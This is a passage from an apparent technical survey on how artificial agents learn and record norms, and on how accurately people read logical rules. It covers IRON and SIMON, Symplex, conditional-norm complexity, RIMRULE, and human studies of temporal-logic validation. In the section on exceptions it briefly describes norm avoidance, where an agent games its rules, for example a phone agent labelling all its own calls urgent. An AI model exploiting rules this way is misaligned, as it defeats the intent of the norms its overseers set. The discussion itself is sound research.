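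The main drawback of allowing any Boolean expression is that a learner needs more evidence. Picking one rule out of 180 takes about 7.5 bits of information, and picking one precondition out of 2⁴⁰ takes 40. A learner with no preference among Boolean expressions has to learn each context separately, so it learns nothing about an urgent call from a friend at a party from an urgent call from a friend at home. The rule IF urgent THEN ring, by contrast, covers 20 contexts. With 40 contexts and about 500 calls per run, a learner can get the extra evidence. Ten more yes-or-no properties would raise the number of contexts to 40,960, most of which would never occur in a run.

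If an agent always acts the same way in the same context, a program can easily find a Boolean precondition that fits the data by using "or" to join every context in which the agent took the action. This precondition is perfectly accurate, but it lists the observations rather than summarising them. A learner of Boolean rules therefore needs to prefer short expressions, and finding the shortest one is hard in general.

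### Giving useful groups a name

A designer can get some of the benefit of "or" by adding general terms to the simpler language. In *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues take three norms that require a car to stop when an ambulance, a police car or a fire engine is on its left, and replace them with one norm about emergency vehicles. The new precondition is as short as the old ones because the designers supply a tree of terms in which "emergency" stands above the three vehicles. This resembles subsumption in the phone agents, except that a broader term replaces a narrower one and no condition is dropped.

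The program IRON monitors a simulated road junction and writes norms for the cars, so its norms are instructions rather than records of habits. When cars collide, IRON looks up what a car in the collision had to its left, in front and to its right one step earlier, and forbids moving forward in that situation. It then scores the norm on *effectiveness*, which measures how reliably following it avoids collisions, and *necessity*, which measures how often breaking it causes them. IRON merges specific norms into a general one only if it has already created all of them and they all score well. If the general norm later scores badly, IRON splits it up again.

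In the experiment, each of the three neighbouring positions could contain a car heading in one of four directions or no car, and a norm could also use "anything" for a position. This allows 6³ = 216 norms and 2²¹⁶ sets of norms, more than 10⁶⁵. But a car can find itself in only 5³ = 125 situations, so there are only 2¹²⁵ ways of deciding where it must stop. Most sets therefore require exactly the same conduct as other sets that can look very different, which is one reason to look for the most compact set.

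In one run where cars ignored the norms 30% of the time, IRON explored 41 norms and settled on five after 1,375 steps. These five contained eight conditions in total and didn't change over the next 10,000 steps. One of them tells a car to stop when a car on its left is heading right, and breaking it usually leads to a collision (its necessity is 0.90). Another tells a car to stop behind a car going the same way. Its necessity is only 0.33, because the car in front rarely stops. A stricter necessity threshold would remove this second norm, so the size of the final set depends partly on how many rare collisions the designer will tolerate.

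IRON generalises only when it has created all three specific norms. If cars never collide with fire engines, it never creates the norm about fire engines, and so never creates the general one about emergency vehicles. Its successor, SIMON, needs only two of the three. In *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues compared the two programs over 200 runs each. The sizes for SIMON below are calculated from the published savings of 42% and 61% for its best version.

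| | IRON | SIMON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norms in the final set | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Conditions in the final set | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| Different final sets across the runs | 173 | 30 |
| Runs that ended with the most common set | 4 | 141 |

SIMON's norms were about as effective as IRON's and far more consistent between runs. This consistency helps anyone interpreting the norms, because if 200 runs of the same simulation produce 173 different sets, the details of any one set are largely accidental.

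The disadvantage is that SIMON issues norms without evidence, such as one to stop for fire engines when no fire engine has been in a collision. If the general norm performs badly for fire engines, SIMON writes the specific norm, switches it off and returns to the norms for ambulances and police cars. But it can detect the mistake only if cars meet fire engines often enough for it to score the norm.

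### Rules with variables

The norm "ring if anyone in the room is related to the caller" needs a variable for the person in the room:

IF there is a z such that InRoom(z) ∧ Family(caller, z) THEN ring

For a fixed group of people, a designer could write this as a Boolean expression with a condition for each pair. A society of 200 people has 19,900 pairs. The expression would also need new conditions whenever someone joined, while the version with a variable would stay the same.

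*Inductive logic programming* is a family of methods for learning such rules. The program receives examples and background facts, such as which cells of a map are road, and searches for rules that cover the examples. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, combine an inductive logic program called ACUITY with a deep Q-network, the type of learner in a RAWL·E agent. They give the system recordings of expert drivers in a traffic simulator and a reward for reaching a goal, but no traffic rules. It then repeats these steps:

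1. The Q-network learns a policy for reaching the goal.
2. Symplex finds an action that this policy prefers but no expert took in the same state, and marks that state and action as invalid.
3. ACUITY searches for a rule that covers the invalid cases so far.
4. Symplex marks everything else that the rule covers as invalid too, and adds penalties for the invalid cases to the reward.
5. The Q-network updates its policy using the new reward.

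In this way the system learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. The road rule, slightly reworded, is

IF car at (B, C) ∧ car goes in direction D ∧ that move leads to (E, F) ∧ ¬onRoad(E, F) THEN invalid

The letters are variables, so the rule covers every cell and every direction. It also applies to a new map once the program has a list of that map's road cells. Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner, which had no variables, recorded 278 separate obligations for squares on one grid.

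Symplex also uses better evidence than that learner, which treated every action it hadn't seen as forbidden. In step 2, Symplex considers only actions that its own policy ranked highest. A norm more plausibly explains why experts passed up such an action than why they passed up one with no benefit. The inference can still fail if the experts wanted something that the reward leaves out.

Variables make the search much larger, because the program must consider which predicates to combine and which of their blanks to fill with the same variable. Someone also has to choose the predicates. ACUITY couldn't have found the road rule without *onRoad* or an equivalent. In full first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one statement follows from others, so learning programs restrict the form of their rules.

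### Norms with deadlines

The preconditions so far can refer to the order of events only if the state contains a memory of them. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) studies conditional norms, which can refer to order without that memory. Each norm has three parts, all Boolean expressions: a condition that brings the norm into force, a state that the norm forbids or requires, and a deadline. The deadline is an event, whereas Oldenburg and Tan's deadlines were numbers of steps. For example, a norm could come into force when a meeting starts, forbid a phone from ringing, and have the end of the meeting as its deadline.

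An agent violates a *prohibition* if the condition holds at some step and the forbidden state occurs at that step or later, with no deadline in between. It violates an *obligation* if the condition holds at some step, the deadline arrives at that step or later, and the required state has not occurred by then.

Dell'Anna and colleagues want to learn these norms from *traces*, which are recorded sequences of states. Each trace is labelled good or bad depending on whether the system met its objective. The objective may be something that no norm can usefully demand. For example, drivers can't directly obey "don't collide", but if collisions always follow high speeds, a norm can forbid high speeds. The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace does.

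They proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, for both prohibitions and obligations. The same holds for finding a set of at most m norms that together separate the traces, and for finding a revised norm within a given distance of an existing one. Designers may want a small revision when people already accept the old norm.

NP-completeness means here that a program can check a proposed norm quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the data, and that a method that found norms quickly for every set of traces could also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Dell'Anna and colleagues show the second part with a translation from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃), and the question is whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes every clause true.

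The translation uses a state s, a state t and two states for each variable: uᵢ stands for "xᵢ is true" and vᵢ for "xᵢ is false". A few short traces force the norm to be "after s, t is forbidden until the deadline", which leaves only the deadline to choose. Other traces ensure that exactly one of uᵢ and vᵢ counts as a deadline, so choosing the deadline amounts to choosing a value for every variable. The clause above becomes the good trace

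s, u₁, v₂, u₃, t

Because t follows s, this trace violates the norm unless u₁, v₂ or u₃ is a deadline. So x₁ must be true, x₂ must be false or x₃ must be true, as the clause requires. A suitable norm therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

No known method is guaranteed to find these norms in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses artificial traces, so real traces may be much easier. A designer could translate norm learning into a satisfiability problem. Programs for such problems can handle formulas with millions of variables, as *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out. If the traces contain only a few distinct states, a program can try every possible norm. With five states, there are 2⁵ choices for each of the three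 parts, or 32,768 norms.

The theorem also does not show how hard it is to find a norm that classifies most traces correctly, though such a norm would often be enough. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave approximate norms and faster heuristic methods to future work. A program can test a norm against a trace in time proportional to the trace's length, so a person or a language model can suggest a norm with a deadline and a simple program can check it against the records.

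Sometimes no conditional norm separates the good traces from the bad ones. Suppose the good trace is s₁, s₂, s₃ and the bad one is s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃. Here s₁ might mean standing in a doorway, which is harmless for one step but causes a problem for two. The language can't separate these traces because it can express which states come between others but not how long a state lasts. Adding a counter to the state would solve this but increase the number of states.

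Bad traces may also be unavailable. Roy and colleagues note that in medicine or driving, collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. With good traces alone, the formula "true" fits, but it permits everything. The strictest description also fits, but it permits only the traces in the data. Roy and colleagues avoid both extremes by limiting the formula's size and looking for the strictest fit within that limit. A formula qualifies if no other formula within the limit fits the examples and permits strictly less. Scheutz and Little's learner has no size limit and comes close to the strictest description in each state, which helps explain why it inferred so many false obligations.

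### Exceptions and conflicting duties

Boolean expressions can handle any exception the author thinks of. Suppose someone should ignore calls in a meeting unless they are urgent. The precondition for ignoring a call is *in a meeting ∧ ¬urgent*. If they should also ignore urgent calls while giving a presentation, it becomes *in a meeting ∧ (¬urgent ∨ presenting)*. But the author has to rewrite the rule for each new exception. A *defeasible rule* holds by default unless a stronger rule overrides it, so the author can add an exception as a separate rule and leave the original unchanged. This isn't possible in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

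Symplex allows exceptions because it penalises breaking a constraint instead of forbidding it, and it gives newer constraints larger penalties. After the system had learned to stay on the road, Deane and Ray gave it new expert recordings on a larger map where a pothole blocked the way. The car could never reach its goal if "stay on the road" were absolute. If the penalty is 5 for leaving the road and 20 for entering the pothole (invented numbers), the car drives around the pothole and returns to the road.

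This exception doesn't appear in the written rules, where leaving the road is still invalid everywhere, so a reader also needs the penalties to predict the detour. The penalties also permit more than the exception, since the car would cut across a field whenever the shortcut was worth more than 5. The order of learning affects the result too, because a system that learned about the pothole first would put the larger penalty on staying on the road.

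The new rule is hard to interpret even by itself. In words, it is

IF car at (B, C) ∧ beforePothole(B, C, D) ∧ ¬(car goes in direction D) THEN invalid

If D is the direction of the pothole, this rule requires the car to drive into it. The rule matches Deane and Ray's description only if D is the direction that leads around the pothole, but the paper doesn't define the predicate. Logical notation makes a rule precise only when its predicates have clear definitions.

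A person can help Symplex record the exception by rejecting the rule "stay on the road" when ACUITY first proposes it and directing the search towards rules that mention the pothole, or by supplying an example that reveals the exception. Deane and Ray report no measurements, so the case study shows that the method can learn such rules but not how reliably or quickly.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also covers reasons that reinstate a norm after an exception has suspended it, such as the presentation in the meeting. It proposes an algorithm to extract both kinds of reason, because writing them by hand may be even harder than writing the norms. It also warns of *norm avoidance*, where an agent exploits the norms, for example by causing the exception itself. A phone agent might learn to label all its own calls urgent.

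A defeasible deontic logic makes both priorities and duties explicit. When an urgent call arrives in a meeting, one rule supports an obligation to ring and another supports an obligation to stay silent. If neither rule has priority, neither obligation follows. If the author ranks the first rule above the second, the obligation to ring follows. The logic separates what ought to happen from what does happen, so it can identify a violation as an obligation that the facts don't fulfil. It can also express a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which comes into force when an agent breaks another obligation. An example is the duty to apologise if a phone rings when it should have stayed silent.

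*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel) applies a related logic to a simulated taxi. With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the destination. This is impossible at pickup, so a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another obligation is violated, requires the taxi to head there. In a hurricane, the taxi must be somewhere safe or else head towards safety. The program counts the obligations and prohibitions each possible action would violate and keeps the actions with the fewest violations. If several remain and all violate something, it uses a ranking of values.

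In one example, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. Going east, north or west would violate the same number of norms, but only west leads towards safety. Since the user ranked safety above duty, the taxi goes west, and the program can give the passenger this reason.

Over 100 episodes, the norms reduced the share of passengers the taxi delivered from 98% to 55%, because it sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. With the norms, it always headed towards safety when it had to. Without them, it failed to do so about seven times per episode.

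The taxi's user wrote the norms and ranked the values. Both would be hard to recover from recorded behaviour alone, because the same trip west could result from a duty, a habit or a preference for western streets. Priorities also make individual rules less informative, since a reader who sees "Stay silent in a meeting" must check every stronger rule to know what the agent should do.

### Rules in plain English

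A language model can apply a precondition that nobody has defined. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, use this to improve agents that answer questions by calling software tools. When an agent fails, a language model compares its attempt with a correct one and proposes an if–then rule. One agent searched directly for a medieval ruler's maternal grandfather and found no data. The resulting rule says, in short:

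IF the question involves a specific family relationship THEN first find the relatives in between, one at a time

RIMRULE keeps a rule only if it improves the answer to the question that prompted it. It then translates each rule into a fixed vocabulary with five fields, including the topic, the recommended action and how strongly the rule recommends it. The agent still reads the English version, because Gao and colleagues consider strict symbolic matching too brittle for messy questions. RIMRULE uses the symbolic version to measure the length of rules and to find those relevant to a new question.

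To reduce the number of rules, RIMRULE uses *minimum description length*, the principle that the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description of the rules and the data. It minimises

α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

where n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the importance of brevity. The program drops a rule, or widens it from one tool to a category of tools, if this lowers the total.

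The second part of the formula gives a penalty of 50.0 when the rules correct 80 out of 100 failures, 69.3 when they correct 50, and 50.0 again when they correct only 20. Further corrections therefore lower this penalty only when the rules already correct more than half of the failures. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would score well, but say that this never happens in practice because the search starts from a set of rules that works.

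They tested the method on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolHop and BFCL, with Llama 3.2, a small language model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Rules given to the agent | ToolHop | BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.5 | 50.1 |
| All proposed rules (72 and 151) | 27.6 | 54.8 |
| Rules merged by a language model | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| Rules pruned by description length (67 and 121) | 31.1 | 56.6 |
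| Pruned rules, but found by comparing English text | 29.4 | 54.1 |

Pruning improved accuracy even though it removed information. Asking a language model to tidy the rules didn't help on ToolHop and hurt results on BFCL, probably because the model merged rules that sounded alike without checking their effects. The last row suggests that a fixed vocabulary is useful even when the agent reads English, since the same rule can be worded in many ways.

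Variable wording would also be a problem for recording norms. RAWL·E counts behaviours by exact match, so "answer important calls" and "pick up if it matters" would count as two behaviours, and both might fall short of 90% adoption. A program could use a language model to check whether two rules mean the same thing, but the count would then depend on the model's output.

English rules have the advantage that different models can use them. The rules that Gao and colleagues derived from Llama 3.2's failures also raised the BFCL scores of three larger models by 1.7 to 4.0 points, but lowered GPT-4o's ToolHop score from 58.1 to 57.4.

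An English rule works only if the model interprets it correctly, and it can become outdated as the model learns. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) therefore updates the rules and the model together. After a group of attempts at a task, the system trains the model on the results. A second, fixed language model compares the attempts with earlier successes and adds, edits, merges, upvotes or downvotes rules. The highest-scoring rules go into the agent's instructions for the next attempt. This improved performance on simulated household tasks and online shopping. As training continues, the model learns some of the habits that the rules describe, so an agent may keep following a rule after someone deletes it.

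The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) also rewrites its own rules after every game, but many of these describe how the game works rather than how to act. To revise rules from experience, a model must generalise well, and *AdaExploreBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models' rules were fragile when the observations contained errors. In its own tests, agents can choose what to try before they commit to a rule. The hidden rules include "and" and "or" rules, ordered lists in which the first condition to hold decides the result, and weighted sums. A weighted sum resembles the vote among an XCS agent's rules, and stating it as a single if–then rule can take a very long precondition.

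## How accurately people read logical rules

People can misread a logical formula even though its meaning is exact, and researchers often overlook this. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) had a program search for short temporal logic formulas that explain an agent's recorded behaviour, and called the results interpretable. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, call the same logic "human-intuitive".

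Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications (requirements written in logic) as interpretable. Three cited social science in support, and none tested the specifications on readers other than the papers' own authors.

Reading a rule can mean several things. The table shows the main tests used in this research, applied to one rule from the berry world: IF high health ∧ medium berries THEN throw.

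| Test | Question for the reader |
| --- | --- |
| Translation | What does the rule mean in English? |
| Checking a record | A healthy agent with some berries ate one. Did it follow the rule? |
| Simulation | What will a healthy agent with some berries do? |
| Counterfactual | Would it still do that if its health were low? |
| Validation | If every agent follows the rule, could one of them still starve? |

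Validation is the broadest test because it covers everything the rule permits. The reader has to look for any course of events in which the agents follow the rule but the result is still bad.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested validation with 62 adults, recruited from a university's volunteer pool and from research groups in formal methods (using logic to specify and check systems). Thirteen were classed as familiar with formal methods.

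After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases from a set of 60. Every case had a map with a blue team and sometimes red agents, which never moved. Blue won by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding red. Beside the map was a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic. An invented example is

G[0,30](row ≤ 3) ∧ F[10,20](at flag) ∧ F[21,30](at home)

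In the specification, G means "always" and F means "at some point". The specification requires Blue to stay in rows 1 to 3 for 30 steps, be at the flag at some point between steps 10 and 20, and be home at some point between steps 21 and 30. Participants had to say whether the specification guarantees a win, cannot be satisfied by any plan, or allows plans that lose. If a red agent stands in row 2, the specification allows plans that lose, because Blue can satisfy it either by going around the red agent or by walking straight into it.

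The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, a version with the symbols put into English and each condition on its own line, and a decision tree.

Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant.

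Participants more familiar with formal methods were only modestly more accurate (rank correlation 0.28). The effect of general education was less clear, since it was significant in the main analysis but not in a follow-up test. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Complexity also made no significant difference, at least between 17 and 49 symbols.

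Participants erred more often by approving invalid specifications than by rejecting valid ones. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, with a large effect size (Cohen's d of 0.82), but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, with an even larger effect (1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. In the invented example, a reader who stops after tracing a safe path around the red agent would approve a specification that also allows a collision.

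### Why approval bias matters to an auditor

An auditor reads rules to find the bad ones, and a reader who leans towards approval misses exactly those. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose that 10 rules in a set of 100 are bad, and three readers check them (the numbers are invented):

| Reader | Good rules approved, of 90 | Bad rules approved, of 10 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
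| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Leans towards approval | 72 | 6 | 76% |
| Leans towards rejection | 54 | 2 | 62% |

The least accurate reader finds the most bad rules but also rejects 36 good ones. Those rejections only call for a second look, whereas a bad rule that is approved stays in use. The middle reader's approval lowers the share of bad rules only slightly, from 10% before anyone read them to 8% of the 78 rules this reader approves.

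The auditor can't rely on confidence to decide which approvals to recheck. Siu's participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases.

### A follow-up with worked examples

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people validate rules better if they first work through examples. Four of the 55 participants thought aloud, and the researchers analysed them separately. The task was a similar game, with operators written as words and only two answers, valid or invalid.

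One group approved or rejected rules without drawing routes. Before approving a rule, the other two groups had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won. Before rejecting a rule, they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. Software told one of these two groups whether each route satisfied the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
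| Routes without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the groups didn't differ significantly. But each group had about 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five percentage points.

The routes that participants drew help explain their errors. When a rule was bad, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. A bad rule can permit many winning routes, so a person can draw three of them correctly and still miss a losing route, which would be enough to prove the rule bad. One participant searched for such a route by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing routes and having software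 display them.

The approval bias did not clearly reappear, since participants were about equally accurate on valid and invalid rules. Drawing three routes to approve but only one to reject may have discouraged approval in two of the groups. The follow-up also collected at most about 500 answers, compared with 1,860 in the first experiment.

Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), in which people judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a temporal formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, for sequences that violated the formula. That comparison came from a round with only 11 students, so it is weak evidence. The bias seems likely, but it needs a larger replication.

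### Easier tests of temporal logic

People do better when they only have to say what a temporal formula means. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for asking about a trained driving agent through structured queries in temporal logic. Participants without training in logic were good at matching queries to English descriptions, choosing from four options each time. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraints on the agent's path. Ignoring a constraint in a norm would mean overlooking part of its precondition.

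Writing logical formulas is harder than reading them. Greenman and colleagues tested students in three years of a logic course, along with 29 researchers who already knew temporal logic. Translating English into formulas produced the most errors, and the researchers made mistakes similar to the students'. For example, "x holds after one or more steps" is X(F(x)), where X means "in the next state" and F means "now or at some later state". F(x) alone is wrong because it is also true if x holds now and never again. A designer who correctly spots a faulty norm may therefore introduce a new fault when rewriting it.

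Even checking a record can mislead readers, because an IF–THEN rule counts as true whenever its precondition is false. For example, "If raining, stop" is true throughout a dry day, whatever the robot does. Brindise and Langbort's software therefore labels a rule at each step as active, satisfied, inactive or violated, so the reader can see whether it applied.

### Rule length and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested simpler rules with no reference to time. Each set described an alien's food preferences in lines such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". A parallel version was about medicines. Participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge because the rules were about aliens.

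The researchers wrote the rules themselves so they could change one feature at a time. They varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of newly defined concepts from one to five. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Medicines, seconds | Recipes, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
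| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, without names | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| Each condition appears once more | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation | +21.0 | +13.7 |

The last row comes from the experiment on length. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Judging by the published p-values, the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for medicines, although the paper's text says they were significant only for recipes.

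A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. Naming the concept didn't help, and participants were faster when the full condition appeared wherever it applied. Rule-learning algorithms that shorten their output by inventing predicates may therefore slow readers down. A familiar term such as "emergency vehicle" may be easier because the reader doesn't have to learn a definition.

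Evidence from logic programs is also mixed. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes experiments that only partly confirmed that extra concepts help when they shorten a program. Encouraging participants to think of meaningful names for the concepts had no confirmed benefit.

None of Lage's changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. The results describe people who could already use such rules, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of 900 recruits. Even they struggled with counterfactual questions. In the experiments on length, their odds of answering these correctly were about a quarter of their odds on simulation questions, or less. Auditors often ask counterfactual questions, such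 as whether an agent would still share if it were less healthy.

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested how well people understood logical statements that agents produced to explain their decisions. The agents drove on a highway, handled emergency triage or played the game of chopsticks, and their statements used only "and", "or" and "not". The domain, the length of the statement and the use of negated connectives all affected comprehension. Properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability predicted comprehension poorly.

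The same rule can be written as *¬(urgent ∧ caller is a friend)* or as *¬urgent ∨ ¬caller is a friend*. Both are true of the same calls, but the first negates a whole "and" expression. A program that records norms could choose between such versions by testing them on readers.

### When learned rules help people more than examples

People can also learn from examples of an agent's behaviour, so a written rule should help them more than the examples alone. Donald Michie made this a standard for machine learning in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains his three levels: a *weak* learner improves its predictions with data, a *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an *ultra-strong* one teaches people to perform better than they could by studying the data themselves. RAWL·E produces symbolic rules, but that doesn't show that people learn from them.

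Researchers measure the benefit as

explanatory effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score from self-study

The score comes from new cases, so repeating the examples isn't enough. A negative result means that the explanation did harm.

The first successful demonstration, in 2018, used an invented chemistry problem. Students who knew logic programming tried to work out which pairs of substances react. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", and only one student in 22 found it. The others averaged 1.8 out of 7 on new cases. After seeing the rule a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.2. Practice doesn't explain most of the gain, because another group that saw the rule straight away averaged 4.3.

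Rules for playing a game had less consistent effects. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses, using text and pictures based on a program's learned strategy. One of its rules amounts to

IF a move gives you two pairs ∧ leaves your opponent with none THEN make it

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose remaining square is empty. A player with two pairs wins on the next turn, because the opponent can block only one of them. The rule for winning a turn later is harder to use, because the player has to imagine two future boards and then apply the two-pair rule.

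Explanations helped only when the rules were short and easy to carry out. Otherwise, participants given explanations did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. Length is therefore only part of a rule's difficulty. A short rule can still require the reader to keep several future situations in mind.

Turning rules into fluent English doesn't reliably help people understand them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught 144 people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in a circuit. Some learned from practice alone, some also read language models' explanations of a learned program, and the rest read short explanations by experts. The groups' performance didn't differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems.

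Among the 56 people who did well on their first attempt, the experts' explanations gave a large advantage on circuits, but the language models' explanations did not. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation. Three language models had rated the longer, machine-written explanations above the hand-written templates that worked in earlier experiments, but their ratings did not predict what people learned. Two of the three had also written explanations.

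### How far short IF–THEN rules avoid the problem

Signal temporal logic is arguably an unfair comparison for precondition–action rules. A rule such as "IF in a meeting THEN ignore" has no time limits or nested operators, and the reader only needs to check the present situation. The evidence supports this objection for a short rule applied to one case, since Lage's participants and most of the chemistry students could use such rules.

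These experiments don't show that short rules are easy to validate, because none of them gave the same readers both kinds of rule and the same task. The low scores in capture the flag may therefore come from the task as much as from the logic. Siu found that English wording didn't improve accuracy and that simpler specifications weren't significantly easier, which suggests that the task matters more. The good results with ASQ-IT also suggest that people can understand temporal logic when they don't have to consider every possible plan.

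Predicting what a set of rules will do is harder than understanding each rule. In the phone simulation, a reader could understand all three rules that applied to Alice's call and still not know whether her phone would ring, because that depended on the rules' combined scores. Each phone agent can hold 30 rules, three times as many as the longest set in Lage's experiments. To find out whether a berry agent could starve, a reader would have to follow four agents for up to 50 steps, because each action changes the situation for the other agents.

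None of these experiments tested readers on norms that a society of agents had learned. The closest are the game rules and the explanations in Booth's study, which describe individual decision-makers. Woodgate et al. and Agrawal et al. evaluated their norms by simulating agents, which doesn't measure how well people understand the norms.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people the norms from a RAWL·E society and asking what a healthy agent with an empty bag will do, a case in which two of the norms conflict. A comparison group could watch recordings of the agents instead, to find out whether people predict behaviour better from the written norms than from recordings.

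## Whether the rules match the agent's behaviour

A person can read a rule correctly and still be wrong about the agent, because the rule may be inaccurate. In a RAWL·E agent, the network picks the actions and the norms module only records them, so the two can disagree. The module's scores don't show these disagreements. For example, a numerosity of 30 shows that the agent used a rule 30 times, but not how often it did something else under the same conditions.

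### Fidelity and coverage

*Fidelity* is the proportion of situations in which the rules give the same action as the policy. For a sample S of states,

fidelity = (number of states in S where the rules and the policy give the same action) / (number of states in S)

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use this measure to test simple models that imitate game-playing networks. *Coverage* is the proportion of states in S in which at least one rule applies. If a state without a rule counts as a mismatch, then

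fidelity = coverage × agreement where a rule applies

For example, rules that apply in half of the states and are right in 90% of those have a fidelity of 45%.

Coverage and fidelity both depend on which steps are sampled. Suppose a berry agent's bag is empty at 60% of its steps, and the agent always moves at those steps. The rule IF no berries THEN move, used alone, then has 60% coverage and 60% fidelity. If an auditor samples only steps at which the agent holds a berry, both drop to zero. If the auditor instead samples the states that the agent normally visits, rare emergencies hardly affect the score, even if the rules get every one of them wrong.

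High fidelity can also be trivial to achieve. Some of the networks that Qian and colleagues tested took the same action at every step, so every imitation matched them. A useful baseline is the score for always predicting the agent's most common action.

### What the view leaves out

Suppose a berry agent can see how far away its neighbour is. When the agent is healthy and has a few berries, it throws one if the neighbour is near and eats one if the neighbour is far. If the view omits distance, the record contains two rules:

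IF high health ∧ medium berries THEN throw

IF high health ∧ medium berries THEN eat

The rules contradict each other, although the agent is perfectly consistent. If the neighbour is near in 70% of these situations, the first rule has a fidelity of 70% in them and the second 30%. Choosing between the rules at random in the same proportions does worse than always predicting a throw, because it matches the agent only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. No single rule with this precondition can exceed 70%. More generally, for rules that use only the view,

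highest possible fidelity = the sum over all views v of P(v) × (share of the most common action in v)

where P(v) is the proportion of sampled states with view v. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit, but adding "neighbour near" to the view raises it to 100% in this example.

An overall fidelity score can hide the problem. If this precondition covers a fifth of all states and the other rules always match the agent's behaviour, overall fidelity is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%. Yet the record is wrong in 30% of the situations where the agent chooses between eating and sharing, and the designer probably cares most about these.

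Woodgate and colleagues limit the view so that their method scales. But when two rules have the same precondition and different actions, an auditor should treat this as a warning that something outside the view may matter, or that the policy may have changed during recording. Deleting the less common rule to tidy the record would remove that warning.

### Records that go out of date

If the neighbours in this example later move away, so that one is near only 20% of the time, the fidelity of the throwing rule falls from 70% to 20%, even though the network has not changed. The rule matched the agent's behaviour during training only because neighbours were usually near. A record can also go out of date if the agent keeps learning after the recording ends.

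Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured a similar loss after training a network on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of the income range and fitting a linear formula to its outputs. Fidelity, the share of variation in the outputs that the formula reproduces, was about 0.65 both within the training range and in the top 10% of incomes, but 0.29 in the bottom 10%. The score from the training range could not be used to predict which change in conditions would make the formula unreliable.

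### From training logs to rule banks

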